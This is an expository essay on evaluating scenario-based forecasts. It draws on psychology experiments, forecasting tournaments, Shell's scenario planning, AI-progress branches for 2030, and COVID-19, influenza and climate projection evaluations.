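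Fox and Clemen argue that availability and the other older explanations can't fully account for partition dependence. Equal shares can't fully account for the fault-tree results either. Students who ignored everything they knew and divided the total equally would have given the last four branches 4/7 of it in the full tree and "all other problems" 1/4 in the pruned tree, a gap of 0.32. The actual gaps were 0.33 and 0.38, but the students gave the battery 0.43, so they clearly weren't dividing the total equally.

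The two effects can also change the probability of a residual branch in opposite directions. A vague label such as "none of these" lowers it. But if someone believes that a surprise has only a 5% chance and λ is 0.7, the pull towards equal shares raises the probability they report to 11% on a list of four branches and 6.5% on a list of ten. Evaluators who compare residual branches from two scenario sets should therefore check how many branches each set had.

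*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this kind to look for a way to reduce the bias. One way that follows from the algebra is to subtract one stated probability from another. If you ask "Will progress be slow or moderate?" and then "Will it be slow?", each question has two possible answers, so both stated probabilities contain the same (1 − λ)/2, which the subtraction removes. With A's beliefs and a λ of 0.7, the stated probabilities are 0.675 and 0.36. Their difference is 0.315, which is 0.7 times A's belief in moderate progress. Repeating this for the other branches gives differences shrunk by the same factor, so rescaling them recovers A's beliefs. People won't follow the formula this exactly, and the method takes more questions.

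### A randomized trial of scenario training

A much larger study found that a short course in scenario thinking can help forecasters, although these experiments might suggest that they should avoid thinking in scenarios. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, the team behind the superforecasters.

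In the first year, researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups. Three groups got no training, three got scenario training and three got probability training. Within each set of three, people in one group worked alone, people in another saw a summary of other people's forecasts, and people in the third worked in teams. The training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and avoid errors such as overconfidence.

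The forecasters then gave probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The first-year scores covered 85 questions. This table shows average Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2, for questions open for at least a month. Each figure is a simple average of the scores for the three ways of working.

| When people forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
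|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.427 | 0.387 | 0.370 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.373 | 0.370 | 0.333 |
| Last week | 0.277 | 0.270 | 0.237 |

Forecasters given scenario training did better than those given no training, and those given probability training did better than both groups. All of these differences were statistically significant in the main test, which adjusted for question difficulty because people could choose which questions to answer. The evidence was weakest for the difference between the two kinds of training (p = 0.026).

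Probability training helped throughout, but nearly all the benefit of scenario training came in the first week, when people had the least information. In that week, teams with scenario training scored 0.36 and teams with no training scored 0.42 (lower is better). In the last week, the scores were 0.24 and 0.22.

The results don't contradict Tetlock's, because participants in the trial learned a different exercise. Their training warned them against predicting too much change, inventing incoherent scenarios and giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%, which are the errors Tetlock's experts made. The scenarios and the warnings always came together, so the trial doesn't show which of them helped.

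In the second year, Mellers and colleagues dropped scenario training and tested only probability training, which again beat no training. *Better forecasting*, which describes all four years of the project's training, says there is limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, and calls the project's training a rare exception.

### From car trouble to 2030

None of these studies tested a scenario set about the distant future. The questions in the 2014 trial stayed open for an average of 102 days, and most had only two possible answers, so the forecasters rarely had to judge whether a list was complete.

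Testing long-range forecasts can take decades. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts about national borders and nuclear weapons that Tetlock's project collected in 1988 and 1997, and the questions could not all be settled until 2022. The researchers chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, because borders and nuclear status change slowly and for reasons that experts understand, neither of which is true of AI progress.

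We can use the fault trees to infer the likely direction of the error in a residual branch, but not its size. If we assumed that B had discounted "none of these" as heavily as the students discounted the missing branches, we would raise its 0.20 to 0.57. I wouldn't make that correction, because the researchers had removed causes as familiar as a flat battery and knew exactly what was missing, whereas nobody can produce the full tree for AI in 2030.

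An organization can test how much its own list affects the answers. It could show half of its experts three branches and the other half the same branches divided into six, then merge the six back into three and compare the answers. If "none of these" gets 20% in one group and 8% in the other, readers should know that before they rely on either number. Asking about "none of these" separately also biases the answers, because a yes-or-no question pulls people towards 50%.

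The same method works for AI forecasters. These experiments show errors in people, and AI models might make larger, smaller or different ones. Researchers can give a model the full list and the pruned list in separate conversations, so that its first answer can't affect its second, and repeat the test thousands of times. They don't have to wait until 2030 for the result, because they can check whether the two sets of probabilities contradict each other before anyone knows which is closer to the truth.

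## Scenario planning and forecasting tournaments as rival standards

Many professional scenario planners don't accept the test used in the experiments above, which measured how scenarios change people's probabilities. They want to change how managers or officials think about the future, and they often refuse to give probabilities. Organizers of forecasting tournaments think a prediction is worth little unless someone can score it. If the planners are right, an outcome outside the scenario set isn't in itself a failure, but they then need to say what would count as one.

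### What Shell wanted from its scenarios

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made scenario planning famous in business. Pierre Wack headed the planning division responsible for it from 1971 to 1981. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right, so managers come to rely on them, and they then fail at major turning points, when managers need them most.

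In 1972, Shell's planners showed managers six scenarios in two groups. In the first group, oil-producing countries held back their output and a supply crisis followed in about 1975. In the second, the world had enough oil. The planners had little faith in the second group and included it to show how much would have to go right for business to continue as usual. One of these scenarios, nicknamed "three miracles", needed large oil discoveries in every region at once, exporters willing to drain their reserves on demand, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Scoring all six scenarios as equally likely would therefore misrepresent what the planners believed.

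Managers found the scenarios interesting, but no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers acted on them. This shocked Wack, and the planners changed their goal. They had wanted scenarios that would compare well with what actually happened, but now they wanted managers to question their own assumptions. According to a 2013 article in Harvard Business Review, Shell-style planning "has never really been about predicting the future".

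The next scenarios, in 1973, treated the price rise as certain but its date as unknown. The planners simulated an oil shock before, during and after an economic downturn. The embargo came that October, about two years earlier than the 1972 scenarios had placed the crisis. Wack's account suggests that getting the date wrong did little harm, because Shell gave its national companies more freedom to make decisions, which helped it adjust faster.

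Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, are more critical of the early years, writing that Shell ignored its first scenarios, including one that anticipated the tripling of oil prices, because the planners had involved too few senior leaders. But they too judge the scenarios by what managers did with them.

Wack's standard still depends partly on accuracy, because he thinks scenarios help when they change managers' assumptions and rest on a sound analysis of reality. Without the second condition, a persuasive fantasy would count as a success. Shell's planners also made claims that someone could have scored. They called the first group of scenarios the most likely, and by 1973 they had ruled out most of the second. Wack's "predetermined" events, which he compares to a flood on the lower Ganges after heavy rain has already fallen upstream, are confident forecasts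 too.

A scenario set can fail because managers ignore it or because bad analysis leads them to make worse plans. An outcome missing from the set doesn't prove that either happened. A company that prepared for an embargo might cope well with a shortage caused by a war that none of its scenarios mentioned.

### Do scenarios change decisions?

Researchers have rarely tested whether scenarios have the effects that planners want. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments, all with students. Two of them had conflicting results on confidence. In Schoemaker's 1993 study, business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios. In a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students who used scenarios became more confident in their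 50-year forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker's study had no control group, and its participants knew more about what they were forecasting, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts who were advising US transport agencies on real investments for the next 30 years, such as highways and ports. The experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. They then spent a day discussing scenarios and answered the same questions again.

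| | State transport department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Investments under review | 16 | 15 |
| Pairs of before-and-after judgments | 343 | 285 |
| Judgments that changed | 55% | 69% |
| Overall confidence | no significant change | 0.811 before, 0.814 after |

The experts changed many of their judgments without becoming more or less confident overall. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible investments, as planners hope. But there was no control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so it is unclear whether a day of discussion without scenarios would have had similar effects.

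Another result is harder to interpret. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario before showing them the others. Experts then became more favorable to investments that did well in their assigned scenario and less favorable to those that did badly, although the random assignment gave them no evidence about which future was more likely. They may have learned how an investment would work in conditions they hadn't considered, or they may have overrated a future because they had just spent a morning imagining it.

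None of this shows that the new judgments were better. The randomized trial of scenario training did measure accuracy, but on questions that lasted months. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review by fp21, found strong evidence for forecasting methods and little for scenario-based ones. It treats this gap as a reason to be cautious about scenario-based methods rather than reject them, since people in the field have shown little interest in testing their methods.

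### The price of questions that anyone can settle

Tournaments avoid this problem by asking only questions with clear answers. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) describe the usual standard, the *clairvoyance test*. Someone who could see the future perfectly must be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, and "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

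Forecasting tournaments ask precisely defined questions, which makes scoring easy but narrows the subject. A forecaster can estimate the chance that a clash with the Chinese navy will kill at least two Americans by December 31. Officials would rather know how far China will threaten US interests over the coming decades, but no one can define "threaten" or "interests" precisely enough to score a forecast about it.

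Tournaments also need questions that resolve soon. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions in the tournament that produced the superforecasters generally had horizons of between a month and a year. The organizers also chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. This is a sensible way to compare forecasters, but it excludes events that almost nobody expects. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, conclude that tournaments are badly suited to questions with extreme stakes and slow feedback.

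### Forecasts scored after 25 years

A few long-range forecasts do have scores. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change.

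The table shows single-term Brier scores, which run from 0 to 1. "Average rate" means giving every country the true share of changes for that period as its forecast probability, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Always "no change" | Average rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
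| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores worsened with time, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. But even at 25 years, the forecasters beat both simple rules. Nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Experts on borders did no better than anyone else.

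Scoblic and Tetlock had written that even the best forecasters become hard to distinguish from random guessers three to five years ahead. The long-range study shows that some subjects are exceptions, but not how many. Its subjects change slowly, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. For the log score, the researchers replaced each zero with 1%, so that score is a poor measure of how well forecasters judged very small risks.

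The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear experts thought this less likely than the others did, and nobody used one, so the experts scored better, with an average of 0.01 against 0.06 at 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had occurred between 1997 and 2007. That one event would have reversed the ranking, with the experts scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73. The researchers recommend the log score when the aim is to discourage people from dismissing catastrophes.

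### Using early signs to choose between branches

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining the two traditions. Planners would write the scenarios, and forecasters would answer a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would indicate which scenario is unfolding. They apply this to the research organization RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050, which range from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". For the triumphant scenario, they ask whether China will control a particular disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international television network will overtake Voice of America among African viewers.

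Forecaster A could do the same for AI in 2030. The cluster below is invented, and real questions would need exact definitions. Each number is A's probability of a "yes" if that branch is true.

| By the end of 2027 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can complete software tasks that take an expert a week | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Shops sell a robot that can tidy an ordinary kitchen | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
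| Annual spending on AI chips is below its 2026 level | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Bayes' rule turns each answer into a change in the odds between two branches:

New odds = old odds × (probability of the answer under one branch / probability under the other)

A starts with 0.45 on moderate and 0.25 on rapid, so the odds are 1.8 to 1 in favor of moderate. If AI can do the week-long software tasks, A multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.90, and they fall to 0.8 to 1, which puts rapid ahead. If no shop sells the robot, A multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.20, and they rise to 3.2 to 1. If spending on chips has not fallen, the odds end at 2.9 to 1. After all three answers, A has 0.03 on slow, 0.72 on moderate and 0.25 on rapid.

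A can update before the questions resolve. A's initial probabilities imply a 42% chance of a "yes" on software. If good forecasters later put that chance at 70%, A can average the probabilities it would hold after a "yes" and after a "no", with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. This raises the rapid branch from 0.25 to 0.39.

The multiplication assumes that, within each branch, the answer to one question doesn't change the chances for another. If A added a second question about software, much of the evidence would count twice. Partly for this reason, Scoblic and Tetlock want the questions in a cluster to be diverse. They also warn that people who have imagined a scenario tend to see signs of it everywhere, which is harder to do when the questions are precise.

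### When the signs fit no branch

Suppose instead that AI can do the software tasks, no shop sells the robot, and spending on chips has fallen. The last column of this table gives A's new probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress, in that order.

| Software, robot, spending down | Probability if slow | If moderate | If rapid | A's new probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, no, no | 0.020 | 0.288 | 0.176 | 0.03, 0.72, 0.25 |
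| Yes, no, yes | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.37, 0.60, 0.04 |

In the second row, A ends up more confident in moderate progress than at the start, even though these answers had only a 3% chance under that branch, because they had an even lower chance under the others. Bayes' rule only compares the listed branches with each other, so A's new probabilities don't show that all of them may be wrong.

To notice the problem, A has to look at the probability of the answers themselves, which is 2.4% averaged over A's three branches. A low probability doesn't by itself show a problem, because any exact set of answers to twenty questions is improbable. A can instead add up the probabilities of all the answer patterns at least as unlikely as the one that occurred. Here the total is 4%, so if the branches and their numbers were right, A would see a result this unlikely about once in 25 clusters. That could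 be bad luck, but it is a good reason to look for a missing branch or a mistake in the table.

Forecaster B can update the residual branch directly, but must first estimate how likely the answers are if "none of these" is true, with no description of the branch to work from. If B treats all eight possible patterns as equally likely, each has a probability of 0.125. The odd pattern then raises "none of these" from 0.20 to 0.56, while the more ordinary answers in the first row lower it to 0.15. The increase depends heavily on B's assumption. If B gave the odd pattern a probability of 0.05 under "none of these", the branch would rise only to 0.34.

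Schoemaker and Phadnis think signals that fit none of the scenarios can be the most valuable, because they suggest that the set needs revision. Their example is the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, which Shell, the Pentagon and Mikhail Gorbachev all failed to anticipate. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi and Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Hickman of Metaculus, describes a method in which the team re-evaluates its scenarios when a question has a surprising answer or one that contradicts a key assumption. An evaluator should still score the original set, since the revised set is a new forecast made with more information.

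### Choosing questions that matter

Planners can reply that a question cluster is only as good as its questions, and that the questions people can settle may not be the important ones. Scoblic and Tetlock partly agree, noting that people can know the probability that Vladimir Putin will leave power without knowing what his departure would mean for Russia's relations with the United States.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how much a question matters. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked which earlier events would change that estimate most, and then which further events would matter if those occurred. This produced a branching diagram, or *conditional tree*, which the researchers turned into 75 questions with definite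 answers.

Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how likely they would think extinction was if it did or didn't happen. From these estimates, the researchers calculated each question's *value of information*, which depends on how far the answer is expected to move a forecaster's belief. A question has a low value if the event would greatly change that belief but almost certainly won't happen.

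The same idea works for A's branches if we measure a question's value by how much its answer is expected to improve the log score. Without any signs, A expects a score of 1.07. Learning the answer on software would lower this to 0.83 on average, so that question is worth 0.24. A question about an event with a 2% chance in the rapid future and no chance in the others is worth only 0.007, even though the event would identify the rapid branch if it occurred.

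McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the AI questions with the most forecasters on two public platforms. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). This supports the planners' complaint about the usual tournament questions, although people often write platform questions because the event itself interests them. It also suggests that better questions are possible, though they take a lot of work to produce.

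The result depends on eight people's predictions of how their own beliefs would change, which nobody can check before 2030. Which questions matter also depends partly on who is asked. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms from AI, while the experts cared more about its capabilities and whether developers had succeeded in aligning it with human intentions.

Making a concern precise can also distort it. One of the most informative questions was about AI systems taking away people's power over their own lives. To make it answerable, the researchers listed specific events, such as an AI system preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A gradual loss of influence that never crossed one of these thresholds would count as a "no". An evaluator can use a panel of judges instead of thresholds, but then has to rely on the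 panel's judgment.

Even if every question in a cluster is precise and important, a future outside the scenario set may first appear in events that no question covers, because people choose the questions to separate the branches they have already thought of. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a broader search at the US Defense Logistics Agency, where 15 experts met every quarter to review signals in five categories. The experts cut a list of about 100 signals to the 20 or 30 most relevant and debated those with managers. Such a review can't produce a Brier score, but it can help forecasters decide which question to ask next.

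## Epidemic and climate projections whose assumptions failed

Epidemiologists project how many people will need a hospital bed if a certain share of the population gets vaccinated, and climate scientists project how much the planet will warm if emissions follow a certain path. Actual vaccination rates and emissions rarely match any of the assumed scenarios exactly. But both fields later have good measurements of what happened, and researchers have used them to work out how to score such projections.

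Suppose a team forecasts that hospitals will admit 10,000 to 20,000 patients a week if 80% of adults are vaccinated by June. By June, only 60% are vaccinated, and hospitals admit 30,000 a week. The team may have a bad model of the disease, or a good model and a wrong assumption about vaccination. Nobody can observe what would have happened with 80% vaccinated, so an evaluator who follows Metaculus' rule for conditional questions voids the forecast.

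Applied strictly, this rule would void almost every such forecast, because numerical assumptions are almost never exactly right. If a scenario assumed 80% vaccination, an actual rate of 79% would void the forecast. Evaluators can instead score only the forecasts whose assumptions came close, or estimate how much a wrong assumption changed the result and correct for it.

### The COVID-19 hub

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, asked independent teams to project the pandemic months ahead under shared assumptions. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) scored the projections from its first two years, keeping only those whose assumptions were close to what happened.

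The hub produced nearly 1.8 million projections, counting each combination of team, scenario, place, week and measure separately. They came from only 14 published rounds and covered a handful of waves, so they are much weaker evidence than 1.8 million independent forecasts would be.

In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks. From the second round on, the organizers created four scenarios by combining two levels of each of two uncertain factors. In January 2022, for example, the factors were how well the Omicron variant evaded existing immunity (50% or 80%) and how much less severe it was than the Delta variant (30% or 70%). Every team gave a median and 11 prediction intervals for each scenario, but nobody assigned probabilities to the scenarios.

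The organizers usually tried to bracket the truth by choosing one level that would prove too low and one too high. Howerton and colleagues found data to check 19 of the 28 factors in the 14 rounds, and the true value fell between the two levels for 14 of those 19. They could not check whether people had followed rules such as distancing as the scenarios specified.

### Deciding which scenarios came close

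To choose which projections to score, Howerton and colleagues first excluded the weeks after an unanticipated variant accounted for more than half of US infections, which removed 79 of the 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they looked for the scenario closest to reality by comparing the assumed vaccination coverage with official records and the assumed properties of variants with later scientific estimates. If they couldn't check a factor, they kept the scenarios for both levels of that factor and weighted them equally. Half of the rounds ended up with one closest scenario and half with two.

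The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, with a median of 16. That average seems to include rounds that no new variant interrupted. The paper lists durations for five interrupted rounds, which average about 15 weeks. The hub needed about five weeks to turn a set of scenarios into published projections, and it left one round unreleased because Omicron arrived first.

This procedure selects projections by their assumptions rather than their outcomes, so it avoids the worst form of the forecaster's dilemma. A team can't get more of its projections counted by always predicting a huge wave. However, new variants caused some of the largest waves, so the evaluation drops some of the weeks that hospitals most needed to prepare for.

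### How the projections scored

The hub combined the teams' projections into a single *ensemble* for each scenario by averaging their probabilities. If one team expects 1,000 admissions and another 5,000, this method keeps both possibilities, whereas averaging the numbers would give 3,000, which neither team expects. From the fifth round, the hub left out the highest and lowest probability at each value.

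Howerton and colleagues counted how often the outcome fell inside the 95% bands. They also calculated the weighted interval score, which penalizes both wide bands and misses. They compared the ensemble with two simpler sources: a forecast that recent levels would continue unchanged, and the four-week-ahead forecast from a separate hub that published new forecasts every week.

| | Cases | Admissions | Deaths |
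|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% bands | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside the median team's 95% bands | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's score divided by that of the "no change" forecast | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's score divided by that of the four-week forecast | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

In the last two rows, a ratio below 1 means that the ensemble did better.

The paper's abstract describes the ensemble's coverage as "near target levels", which is generous, because outcomes fell outside the 95% bands about four times as often as they should have. Most individual teams did far worse, with outcomes falling outside their bands more than half the time. The ensemble scored best in 19 of 42 comparisons (three measures in each of 14 rounds) and was among the top three in 39.

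The hub's projections did worse than the four-week forecast, which is understandable because the four-week forecasters had newer data for most of the weeks. But the comparison also favored the hub in one respect, because the hub offered four scenarios and the evaluators kept the closest, while the other forecasters had to give a single forecast. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing scenarios afterwards may "tip the scales".

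The ensemble's median correctly projected whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It was weakest at anticipating increases, projecting only 24% of them.

### A bad premise or a bad model

By checking assumptions and projections separately, evaluators can tell apart rounds that would otherwise look alike.

| Round | Did the true values fall between the assumed levels? | How good were the projections? |
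|---|---|---|
| 6, before the Delta wave | Yes, for both factors | Very poor on timing and size |
| 12, during the first Omicron wave | Yes, for both factors | Very good |
| 13, after that wave | Yes, for the one factor with data | Poor, and worse further ahead |
| 16, from late 2022 | No, both booster levels were too high | Good on the size of waves, weaker on timing |

In round 6, the models appear to have been bad even though the premises were good, while round 16 shows that projections can do well even when a premise is wrong. Howerton and colleagues also compared projections across all rounds. If the models were good and the evaluators had picked the right scenarios, the projections for those scenarios should have scored better than the rest. They did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, projections may have been accurate despite faulty models or premises.

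Whether a miss counts as a failure of the premise or of the model also depends partly on what the designers wrote down. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes for the failure in round 6: vaccine protection faded faster than expected, Delta differed from earlier variants in more than how easily it spread, and people changed their behavior when cases fell in early summer. None of these was one of the round's two factors, so the evaluation treats them as modeling errors. If the designers had made fading protection a factor and set both levels too low, the same miss would have been partly a failure of the premise.

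In *Ensemble2*, Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about the Delta rounds, noting that some of the causes could have been part of the scenario design. A cleaner test, which Howerton and colleagues recommend for future work, is to rerun the models with the correct assumptions. Any remaining error then comes from the model, provided the teams change nothing else in hindsight.

### Scoring all four scenarios together

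Bay and colleagues merge all four scenarios into one forecast, which avoids having to choose the closest. For each quantile, such as the top of the 95% band, they use the median of the four scenarios' values. In ten later rounds, the merged forecast was usually competitive with the best single scenario, which nobody could have identified in advance. In the first round they examine in detail, from January 2022, the merged forecast's 95% bands contained 94% of outcomes.

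This method suits scenarios that mark the limits of a range, with reality expected somewhere between them. It can fail when the scenarios are real alternatives. If the 95% bands of four scenarios end at 10,000, 12,000, 20,000 and 40,000 admissions, the merged band ends at 16,000 and could exclude the wave that the worst scenario described. The same method would turn forecaster A's three AI futures into a confident forecast of moderate progress. Bay and colleagues suggest averaging probabilities instead when scenarios are not meant to bracket the truth.

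Merging the scenarios into one forecast also tests the choice of scenarios, because badly chosen scenarios produce a bad combined forecast. But Bay and colleagues also exclude the weeks after a new variant made the assumptions obsolete, so their scores still leave out the largest surprises.

### Later seasons of COVID-19 and influenza

The hub's later projections show why evaluators should score a wave's size and timing separately. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports a round with six scenarios, which combined three vaccination policies with two speeds at which the virus could evolve to evade immunity. All six put the main peak in December or January. The country instead had a large wave in August and a smaller one in January.

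A likely explanation is that every scenario had the virus evading immunity at a steady rate over the year, either 20% or 50%, whereas the actual variants evaded it more in summer and less in winter. The 95% bands for weekly deaths still contained close to 95% of outcomes.

Loo and colleagues count this good coverage as support for their projections. They also write that differences from reality do not undermine the projections, which only describe what would happen under each scenario. By that reasoning, good coverage shouldn't count as support either.

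A better defense of the projections is that the round's main purpose was to compare vaccination policies. In the projections that assumed fast viral evolution, vaccinating everyone instead of only high-risk groups prevented another 28,000 hospital admissions. Such a difference can be useful even if both totals are wrong, but nobody can check it directly because only one policy can happen. Errors in timing can also affect it. A summer wave arrives before the autumn vaccines and leaves people with some immunity, so the projections may have overstated the benefit of vaccination.

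The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had the opposite result with its two scenarios for the following winter. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the scenarios predicted the date of the peak to within about a week but overestimated its height. They differed in whether a variant with a moderate ability to evade immunity emerged. No such variant had spread widely by May 2026, so the premise of the milder scenario seems to have held. The error must have another cause, and CDC lists immunity from a large summer wave, milder illness and less testing as possible causes.

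The same evaluation shows how an accurate forecast of a total can hide a miss in one of its parts. CDC had expected the combined winter peak for COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) to be within 20% of the previous year's, and it was about 15% lower. But CDC had also expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar to or higher than the previous year's, and it was less than half as high. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar and colleagues, 2025) reports projections for an earlier season that likewise captured the combined peak but missed the separate waves of COVID-19.

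Whether an outcome falls outside every branch can depend on whether the evaluation accounts for timing. *The accuracy of forecasted hospital admission for respiratory tract infections in children* compares four scenarios with admissions of young children in Norway. In November 2021, hospitals admitted 1,810 children, while the scenarios had projected between 283 and 1,288 for that month. The most severe scenario had projected 2,664 for January, when the actual number was 359. Admissions therefore exceeded all four scenarios when compared for November, but were within the scenarios' range when only the heights of the peaks are compared.

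When the hub's organizers added influenza in 2022, they addressed this by asking for the size and date of the peak as separate forecasts, since weekly bands can blur peaks that different simulations place in different weeks (Loo, Howerton and colleagues, 2023, *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*). According to *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States*, the first four influenza scenarios combined higher or lower vaccine impact with different levels of existing immunity.

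*Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* (Fiandrino, Paolotti and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for assigning probabilities to the influenza scenarios during the season. As hospital data arrive, the method selects the simulated epidemics that fit the data and updates each scenario's probability. Tested on the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25, it identified the most likely scenarios early and was more accurate than the original projections.

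Part of that gain comes from having newer data. The method also bases a scenario's probability on how well its projections fit the hospital data, not on whether its assumptions were correct. A scenario with the wrong vaccination rate could therefore get a high probability because a second error cancelled the first.

### Correcting climate projections

Climate scientists can seldom rely on a scenario that nearly matches what happened, because none is likely to get every greenhouse gas right for decades. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, notes that some old studies assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, well above the real level. Even a perfect climate model would have predicted the wrong temperature from that assumption.

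Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), therefore corrected for the gap. Their correction uses *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square meter. They divided the temperature change by the change in human-caused forcing, both in the model and in the real world:

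Implied response = 3.7 × (temperature change / change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square meter, so the result is roughly how much the planet would warm during a gradual doubling.

Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing increase of 1.5, and the world warmed by 0.6°C from an increase of 1.0. The temperature projection was 50% too high, but both pairs of figures imply the same 2.2°C of warming per doubling of CO2. The model's climate response was therefore correct, and the error came only from its emissions assumption.

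Hausfather and colleagues applied this correction to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, using data up to 2017. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent on temperature alone, and 14 were consistent after the correction.

The correction made five projections consistent and one inconsistent. The average *skill score*, on which 1 is a perfect projection and 0 is no better than assuming no change, stayed at 0.69. Eight of the 17 projections scored better, eight scored worse and one scored the same.

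| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, high emissions (A) | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle (B) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, low emissions (C) | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Only Mitchell's projection stopped being consistent with observations after the correction. Like several others from the 1970s, it ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made the projected climate react too strongly. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. The two errors largely canceled out, so the temperature projection was excellent partly for the wrong reasons. Fair scoring has to correct for lucky successes like this one as well as for unlucky failures.

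Hansen's Scenario B overestimated warming by about 54%, but the failure is excusable. The scenario assumed forcing that grew 27% faster than it really did, which accounts for a little more than half of the error. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of roughly 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. The scenario's carbon dioxide levels were close to the real ones, and the excess forcing came mainly from methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases.

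### When a correction can be trusted

The correction works because warming is nearly proportional to forcing when forcing changes slowly. Scientists have physical reasons to expect this relationship, and earlier studies found it in the twentieth-century response to human-caused forcing.

The condition fails in Hansen's Scenario C. Forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000, but the model kept warming because its oceans were still responding to earlier increases. Dividing that warming by a small change in forcing makes the climate look too sensitive. Hansen used the same model for all three scenarios, so a perfect correction would give them similar scores. The actual correction gives A and B scores of 0.81 and 0.79, but C gets 0.28. Running one model under several scenarios is therefore a useful test of the correction.

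McKitrick (2020) also disputes the statistics, arguing that Hausfather and colleagues misspecified their main regression and that a better specification helps reconcile their results with a 2018 study by Lewis and Curry, who found climate models inconsistent with observations. The consistency test is also lenient when measurements are noisy. For a projection published in 2001, the corrected skill score could be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98, so passing the test is weak evidence that the projection was accurate.

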